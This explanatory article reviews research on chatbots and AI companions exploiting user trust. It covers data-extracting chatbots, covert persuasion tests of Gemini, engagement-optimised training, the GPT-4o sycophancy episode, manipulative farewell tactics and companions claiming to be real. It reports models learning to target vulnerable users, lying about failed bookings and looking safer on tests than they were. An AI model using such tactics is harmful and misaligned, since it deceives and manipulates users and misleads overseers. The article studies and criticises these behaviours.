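# How chatbots and AI companions can exploit users' trust

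## What is the risk, and why do people trust a program that talks?

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing to predict the next word. People ask chatbots for recipes and for comfort, and often talk to them much as they would to another person. This creates a risk that people will confide in a chatbot, or follow its suggestions, with more trust than the program or the company behind it has earned.

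*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue of 21 risks compiled at the AI laboratory DeepMind, illustrates this one with an invented exchange. A user asks what to cook for dinner. The chatbot replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling today. A friend might ask the same thing, but this user wanted a recipe and is now about to describe their emotional state to a company's software.

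### How the harm would come about

Weidinger and colleagues describe how a chatbot's use of language can lead to harm. Normally only people talk in sentences, so users tend to see a program that does so as human-like and give it some of the trust they would give a person. They then reveal thoughts, opinions and emotions that would otherwise be hard to learn. Whoever captures this information can use it for surveillance or to build a more addictive product. The chatbot could also harm users directly, by choosing topics and framing questions in ways that draw out more than they meant to say, or that change what they believe and do without their noticing.

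Some users may trust a chatbot because they see it as human-like but not human, and so unable to judge them. Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental health company Woebot, has said that removing the human from the conversation removes the stigma. If so, a notice that the speaker is a machine would correct users who mistake it for a person, but it would also reassure those who fear being judged that it is safe to confide.

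Weidinger and colleagues classed all this as an "anticipated" risk, meaning its likelihood and circumstances still needed analysis. In the conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), Weidinger, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and their co-authors said they had inferred such risks from other language technologies and had not yet observed them in language models.

The evidence in 2021 was thin, and none of it showed a person confiding in a large language model and coming to harm. Ischen and colleagues had found that people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Google's People and AI Research group had warned that users who confuse an AI with a person sometimes disclose more than they otherwise would. In customer service, people more often accepted intrusiveness from chatbots they found helpful, which suggests tolerance more than trust. Two programs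 that negotiated with each other had also learned to deceive without anyone designing them to, but they were deceiving each other, not people.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared chatbots with recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or game for a user. Researchers had linked such systems to polarisation and lower well-being, and one study found that video recommenders induced excessive use. Chatbots might have similar effects if developers tune them to the same measures of success. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on how a company tunes its product, which outsiders often cannot see. The comparison may also understate the problem, because a chatbot can ask users about their mood, while a video feed has to infer it from clicks.

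### Why people respond to programs as if to people

People trusted programs that talk before language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. ELIZA followed simple hand-written rules, but people confided in it, which disturbed Weizenbaum.

In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers in general. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes experiments by Nass and co-authors in which participants treated computers politely and applied gender stereotypes to them, despite knowing they were machines. Later researchers have qualified the finding, suggesting that people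 adjust how sociably they behave to a technology's human-like cues rather than applying one fixed social script to every device.

Psychologists call the attribution of human traits to non-human things anthropomorphism, and regard it as largely involuntary. According to one influential account, people know far more about people than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to fill gaps in their understanding of other things. Wanting company strengthens the tendency. When researchers made participants more aware of their own loneliness, those participants saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human. Language models produce many humanlike cues, partly because they learn from text in which people describe their own lives. In an analysis of common sources of training dialogue, cited by Gabriel and colleagues, a fifth of the conversations contained remarks that would imply human traits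 if a machine made them, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

Turing tests measure whether people can tell a program from a person. In the three-party form, a judge exchanges text with a human and a program and must say which is which. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments of this kind by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a specific character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA.

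The latest result comes from Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail the test in Finnish, a language with much less training text than English, but it passed. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, though a sample this small could have missed a modest ability to tell the model from a human. The judges did worst when they relied on language and took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The model wrote its own instructions for the role from the same description of the game that the participants received, and the researchers added only a length limit. Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human-like but were less able to work out what this would take, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 could do both.

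In contrast, *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely, found that only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human, and concluded that claims of a pass were premature. GPT-4 is much older than ChatGPT 5.2, so this is weak evidence about current systems, and the difference in procedure may also have affected the result. Experience with chatbots seems to offer little protection. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that among 284 participants in Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use was consistently related to accuracy.

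The risk exists even when users know they are talking to a program. Weidinger and colleagues point to research in which people gave more social responses to more human-like chatbots, even though they knew these were chatbots. The Turing-test results matter most when someone conceals a bot, as in a scam. The older finding about social rules is more relevant when a user asks an openly artificial assistant about dinner.

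### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

Trust is also what makes good advice work. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, observe that rapport makes people more receptive to sound arguments and to manipulation alike, so it matters where one ends and the other begins. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, restate the earlier definitions as follows:

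- **Persuasion** is any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. It is rational persuasion when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with open goals, and leaves the person free to weigh them.
- **Manipulation** is persuasion that deliberately gets round or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information.
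- **Deception** is the special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.
- **Nudging** alters the way a choice is laid out.
- **Coercion** forcibly restricts the choices a person has.

Suppose a chatbot asks a user to renew a subscription. It could say that the plan ends on Friday, give the price, list what the free version lacks and mention that the user opened the app on only four days last month. That is honest persuasion, even though the company wants the money, because the user can check each point and decide against renewing. Now suppose the user has told the chatbot about a recent divorce, and it writes that it would hate to see the user lose someone else and that there are only ten minutes left to decide. This appeal relies on guilt and hurry, and gives the user no reason to think the service is worth its price. If the deadline is false, the message is also deceptive.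 A renewal box that the company has ticked in advance is a nudge, while a threat to publish what the user said about the divorce is coercion.

Real messages usually mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Authors also define the terms differently. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation, but Weidinger and colleagues quote a definition of nudging as the use of flaws in human judgement, which sounds much like manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues include default settings among the mechanisms of AI persuasion.

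### Must a manipulator intend anything?

The word "deliberately" makes these definitions hard to apply to chatbots. Daniel Susser and co-authors, whose account of manipulation El-Sayed and colleagues draw on, also require the influence to be intentional, and it is far from clear that a language model intends anything. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to maximise renewals, and the training happens to favour messages about loneliness because lonely users then pay. No engineer chose those messages. If neither the model nor the staff intended the influence, then by these definitions nobody manipulated the user, even though a cynical salesman would have written the same messages.

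One response is to attribute the intention to the developers. This works when they planned the effect, but Gabriel and colleagues note that manipulation may also result from a badly specified training objective or from design meant to keep users engaged. Another response is to use a less demanding definition of intention. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that AI assistants can deceive in the sense of literally intending someone to believe something false, but they acknowledge work that defines intention in operational terms, and such a definition could apply to near-future assistants.

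El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative *outputs*, so a researcher can assess a transcript without settling what goes on inside the model. An output qualifies if it is likely to change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition is more practical for protecting users but less helpful for assigning blame, where motives still matter. Gabriel and colleagues treat both malice and indifference to a person's interests as hallmarks of impermissible influence. A company that discovers why its loneliness messages sell and keeps sending them would fit that description, regardless of whether the model has motives.

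### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages a person's autonomy or control over their own reasoning. Outcome harm comes from the results. If a company guilts a user into renewing a subscription, the user may enjoy the service and be able to afford it. On this view, the company has still wronged the user, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

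Good arguments can also lead to harm. An AI system might use them to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Developers find such outcomes hard to foresee because they vary so much with circumstances. Advice to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. This is one reason El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of persuasion rather than its outcomes.

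Akbulut and colleagues measure the two kinds of harm separately, using a proxy for each. Their proxy for process harm is a model's *propensity*, or how often it uses manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or fear. Their proxy for outcome harm is its *efficacy*, or how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after a conversation with it. Efficacy is the weaker proxy, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and a change of mind need not hurt them.

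### When trust is warranted, and what a relationship changes

Gabriel and colleagues consider trust justified when there are good reasons to think the trusted party deserves it for the task in question. They distinguish *competence trust*, the belief that an assistant can do the job, from *alignment trust*, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. For example, a user might see an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit their tastes, when its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant may be very good at booking holidays, but the user is wrong about whose interests it serves. This mistake is hard to discover because the company knows what the system optimises for and the user does not. A friendly manner encourages alignment trust without providing any evidence that it is justified.

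Even a well-meaning developer could put users at risk. For example, a medical assistant trained on forum posts by amateurs could give convincing but unsafe advice.

Some philosophers consider it a category error to talk about trusting a machine. They argue that a person can rely on a machine to behave predictably, but that trust involves expectations about motives and commitments, which machines lack. Gabriel and colleagues still use the word, partly because users experience the relationship as one of trust and partly because trust in a product can come from trust in its makers. The objection still has some force because it draws attention to the company, which does have motives.

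Repeated contact increases the risk because it is how people ordinarily form close relationships, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations adds a sense of continuity. Users may become emotionally dependent, relying on the assistant for comfort so much that they find it hard to give up. Gabriel and colleagues warn that this can weaken users' ability to make free and informed decisions. Dependence can develop without anyone planning it, because anthropomorphism is largely involuntary, but companies can encourage it by design, which is a particular concern with companion apps. The relationship is also lopsided in that an assistant, unlike a friend, can take advantage of someone without risking that person's anger or loss of respect.

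Dependence can be practical too. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a support programme because an AI assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the developer then withdraws the product, the user loses help they relied on. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the moral considerations behind the duties of doctors and therapists plausibly extend to developers whose users depend on them in this way. They also doubt that people's tolerance for advertising in a shop carries over to an assistant that acts as a friend or therapist.

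## Can a chatbot draw out private facts or change minds?

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues warned that human-like chatbots would encourage self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. They relied partly on an experiment by Ischen and colleagues, which gives the warning limited support. Participants disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one and were more willing to follow its recommendations. They also saw it as more human, which was associated with fewer worries about privacy. But the human-like chatbot had no such advantage over a website, which participants rated as equally human-like. The machine-like chatbot may simply have put people off, so the experiment is weak evidence that a human-like chatbot leads people to disclose more than a website would.

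A program's behavior may matter as much as how human it seems. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that reciprocity and sequence affected whether consumers gave intimate information to a computer that asked for it. Reciprocity means that the computer first offers some information about itself, and sequence is the order in which it moves from casual questions to intimate ones. Moon also found evidence that an intimate exchange could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions.

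Reciprocity can also backfire. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside an industrial robot arm that made small talk. With half of them, the arm also talked about fictional past experiences. Those participants disclosed less than the others and had a weaker sense of working as a team. People are unlikely to expect personal stories from an industrial arm, so the result may not apply to a companion app whose character has a name and a life story.

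### What people tell ChatGPT

Outside the laboratory, people disclose a great deal without special encouragement. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 138,000 conversations donated by 300 regular users, who obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law. The researchers used GPT-4o to label each turn (one user message and its reply). Users revealed personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns.

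Users disclosed personal data in more than 35% of the turns labelled as treating ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% of those labelled as treating it as an advisor or an assistant. But companion turns made up 14% of the total, so by these figures roughly three-quarters of the turns with personal data came from more practical use. More than half of the conversations about job applications and drafting emails included personal data, often because the task required it.

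Users also disclosed somewhat more in turns where ChatGPT used human-like language, such as expressions of feeling (26%, compared with 20% in other turns). A painful subject could easily prompt both, so this does not show that the language caused the disclosure. GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect, matching human judgement 79% of the time for personal data and 72% for roles.

### Chatbots designed to collect personal data

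Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when a chatbot actively seeks such data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models (a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from Mistral) with four strategies:

- The **ordinary** chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
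- The **direct** chatbot openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The **benefit-first** chatbot dealt with the user's request and then asked.
- The **empathetic** chatbot did the same, but also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users that it would not judge them and would keep their answers confidential.

Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, and the researchers explained its real purpose afterwards. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories.

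All three data-seeking chatbots drew out significantly more personal information than the ordinary chatbot. The direct and benefit-first chatbots collected similar amounts, and the empathetic one collected less. Zhan and colleagues still describe the empathetic strategy as the most effective, because people were more comfortable with it and answered more truthfully. Participants trusted the empathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and found its questions about as relevant. They considered the direct and benefit-first chatbots riskier, and one person complained of feeling interrogated.

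Many participants protected themselves by lying. The researchers checked a sample of answers against details participants had already given the recruitment platform, and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or benefit-first chatbot, four to an empathetic one and three to an ordinary one. All three types of data-seeking chatbot asked for personal details at similar rates, so the difference probably lies in how they asked. Fewer but more truthful answers may be more useful to someone collecting data.

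The comparison with the ordinary chatbot is less informative because that chatbot rarely asked for personal data, so it mainly shows that people disclose more when asked. Zhan and colleagues also tested whether conversation adds anything to a plain request. They gave 50 other people an optional form and told them that their answers would make a later chat more personal. Only 12 (24%) filled in any of it. With the large Llama model, 97.5% of people who talked to the benefit-first chatbot and 93% of those who talked to the empathetic one disclosed something personal. They also went well beyond the topics on the form. One person who wanted honeymoon advice described their mother's disapproval.

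This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of conversation. The form let people skip everything with one click, while chatbot users had to dodge each question separately. The researchers also chose the two most successful chatbots for the comparison. Even so, the skip button alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. People mostly disclosed mild details. They gave their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health and income much less often. They may also have felt safe because a university was running the study.

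A company can gather intimate data without designing a chatbot to extract it. In 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and concluded that all but one might share or sell users' personal data. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health data in 21% of them. ChatGPT also keeps notes about its users for use in later chats, and it had saved more than 95% of these notes without an explicit request from the user.

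### Chatbots told to change minds

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied persuasion by testing the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while it pursued a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it:

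- **Policy:** They gave their opinion of a national policy, and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus for taking part.
- **Finance:** They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus.
- **Health:** They chose between two food supplements, and could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

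The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

To measure how often Gemini used manipulative cues, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight of them, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. These rates are estimates, because the judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones, where human judges also disagreed.

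The table gives the efficacy results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after a chat with the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. In each cell, the first number is for chatbots instructed to manipulate and the second is for chatbots given only a covert goal. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
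|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became much stronger | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| View switched sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini was most effective in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it was promoting, or had no preference, 49% became much more committed after a manipulative chat, compared with 17% after reading the cards. In policy it changed opinions and won signatures, but had no clear effect on donations. In health it had little effect, and the version with only a covert goal strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did.

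These differences depend partly on the cards. The health cards were written as customer reviews and strengthened the views of 58% of eligible readers, a larger share than the manipulative chatbot achieved in finance. The finance cards had little effect, so the chatbot could more easily outperform them. Gemini also seems to have performed poorly on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the conversation stiffer.

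Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two. In policy and health, for example, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay, even though their views strengthened less often. But the researchers combined the chat and card groups for this comparison, so it shows how readily people in each country changed their views or acted, not how vulnerable they are to chatbots.

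### Why more manipulation did not bring more influence

The policy experiments offer the clearest test because they are the only ones in which the researchers counted cues. When Gemini was told to manipulate, the share of its replies with a cue more than tripled, but none of the four outcomes changed significantly. Across all three subjects, the two versions of the chatbot differed significantly on only three of 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

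One reason may be that some manipulative cues put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it had disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The causation could also run the other way, if Gemini appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

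Another likely reason is that ordinary argument accounted for much of the effect. Even with only a covert goal, Gemini could answer questions, respond to objections and keep presenting one side. More than 90% of its replies in the policy chats contained none of the eight cues.

The control group's cards were also one-sided, so the experiment compares a biased conversation with biased reading material. People who chatted may have changed their minds more because they were manipulated, or because a conversation is more engaging and lets them ask questions. A third group talking to an honest chatbot would help to separate these explanations. Akbulut and colleagues ran a version in which the model simply helped users decide, and cues appeared in only 1.9% of its replies. But other language models played the users, so this version provides no evidence about changes in human beliefs.

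Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour have the same limitation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with a language model playing the user each time.

### Facts, personal details and a covert experiment

Other work supports the idea that argument matters more than emotional pressure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports large experiments on political issues. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise them, the amount of factual information in a model's replies did more to persuade people than the model's size or any tailoring to the individual. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A chatbot that overwhelms someone with false claims is manipulating them by misrepresenting information, even if its tone is reasonable.

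The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots persuade better when they tailor arguments to the person. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged short online debates between 900 people and either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation. Neither study gave the model nearly as much private information as a companion app might hold about a user.

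Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion in a more realistic setting, but without participants' consent. Between late 2024 and early 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as humans, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and some comments drew on personal traits that a model had guessed from users' earlier posts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. When they complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher and the team decided not to publish.

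A draft reported that users credited the AI comments with changing their view at several times the usual rate for human comments. This is weak evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign users to human or AI replies, and an acknowledgement on a forum may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The experiment does show how easily undisclosed bots can enter a community that depends on good faith.

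### Strangers in short conversations

Most of these experiments involved people who were new to the chatbot and would never use it again. Participants in the study by Zhan and colleagues had a single session, and those in the Gemini experiments could stop after five exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need testing.

Longer relationships could increase disclosure. Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, note that in a single session people tend to tell robots less than they tell other people, but disclose more to a robot over repeated sessions. The effect on persuasion is harder to predict. A long-term user may trust a companion's advice more, but people deciding about their savings may be harder to sway than study participants with no stake in a fictitious fund.

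The ChatGPT histories come closest to filling this gap, since the donors had used the program for almost two years on average. Karnam and colleagues found that users took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in 42% of companion conversations, compared with 34% of assistant conversations and 25% of advisor conversations. But they counted any follow-up question or request for more information at the end of a reply as an attempt to steer the user, so users who accepted may have been influenced or may just have wanted to keep talking.

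## How do companion apps act on attachment, and what does it do to users?

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most make money from subscriptions, advertising or paid extras, which gives the companies behind them a reason to keep users talking. A company can do this without anyone writing a manipulative message, by favouring whatever replies users respond to.

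### Manipulation that nobody designed

Researchers at Chai explained how they did this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They started with a language model trained on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made replies bland. They then used records of 50 million partial conversations to train a second, smaller model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and sent the one the smaller model scored as most engaging.

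Filtering replies this way made conversations up to 70% longer in tests on the live app. In a 30-day test on new users, the best version increased the share still using the app on day 30 by 30%, relative to users who got unfiltered replies. That version favoured replies that kept the conversation going and did not lead users to request a different reply. A version that filtered only for continued conversation produced longer chats but a smaller gain in retention (12%). The researchers judged success by conversation length, retention, star ratings and requests for a new reply, so a chatbot could do well on these measures either by telling a gripping story or by pleading with users not to leave.

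Chai's method chose between replies but left the chatbot itself unchanged. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user feedback, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of what users rate highly. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training.
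2. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
4. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped improving.

At first, every simulated user was willing to reward bad behaviour, and harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Users could not see when a booking tool failed, and in those cases the model claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip.

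The researchers then made most of the therapy users harder to exploit. Even when only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model behaved the same way without those hints. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

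Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training, which often reduced the harm. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

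No real person took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. So the experiment shows that training can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how often commercial training does so.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

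OpenAI had no test for flattery before it launched the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. Users' approval can therefore count in favour of a model that serves them badly, though OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

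### What happens when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines whether companion apps manipulate users who try to leave. The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells sent to each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then checked whether each reply used any of six manipulative tactics.

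The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had a rate of 0%. The researchers' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

These figures measure how often the apps use manipulative tactics. To measure how well the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics, assigned at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table combines the two studies. The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

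| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user or forbids them to go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
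| Suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people in the chat significantly longer than a plain goodbye did. In the most effective tactic, which was also the mildest, the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing "before you go", which made people curious enough to stay. Anger also led people to send more messages and write more words, but not to spend more time, which suggests they stayed briefly to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter after a single short chat, so this result may not apply to a companion someone has known for years.

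People who stayed longer had not necessarily changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, and 75% of those people repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. In a separate experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that uses these tactics may therefore prolong a chat briefly but lose the user as a customer.

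Users may also leave most conversations without a farewell for the app to exploit. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real conversations and found that users said goodbye in only 12–23% of them, though more often in longer chats.

The audit does not explain where the tactics came from. They appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. Some may come from users. Character.AI, for example, hosts characters that its users create, and a character may be clingy because its creator wanted it that way. Chai had published a method for choosing engaging replies, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. Its system may have changed since 2023, but the result is a reason not to assume that training for engagement always leads chatbots to plead with users who try to leave.

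### Longer relationships and claims to be real

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats. Some described companions that pushed the relationship forward, such as by proposing marriage, or that asked for care. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and expressed doubt when she swore she did. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The student then asked what was worrying it.

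These accounts suggest that guilt and a sense of duty may matter more once a relationship exists. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) similarly cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting their account.

In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, which may explain the threat better than the company's wish to retain customers. The interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers recruited people through online communities and participants chose which chats to share. The behaviour is also not confined to companion apps, since six of the 16 participants had relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

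Several companions claimed to be real, a kind of false claim that can mislead some users and comfort others. One user came to think that hers "probably really did love me". When another user, travelling alone, sent her companion a photo, it recommended a nearby restaurant where it said it had eaten on a business trip. She knew it had made this up, but felt less lonely anyway.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger, had repeatedly told a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. Reuters also obtained Meta's internal chatbot standards, which, as Knox and colleagues note, explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Meta said it had removed that passage after Reuters asked about it.

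In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The same year, a Belgian man took his own life after weeks of conversations about climate change with a chatbot on the Chai app. His widow blamed the chatbot for his death.

Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote in such cases, but not whether the person would have come to harm without it or how often similar conversations end safely. The same problem arises in lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of young users.

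### What users feel when a companion changes

In 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, and many users reacted as if they had lost someone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. The later posts expressed more sadness and contained more language suggesting poor mental health. People were also upset when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5, but the Replika posts contained stronger signs of loss.

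People who post on Reddit may be unusually attached, but surveys of active Replika users also found strong attachment. These users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked their assistant below all their human relationships.

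People attached to an AI companion may carry that attachment over to other chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had an AI companion talked once a week to a generic chatbot. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. The study did not include people without companions, who might have warmed to the chatbot just as quickly.

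### What randomised trials have found

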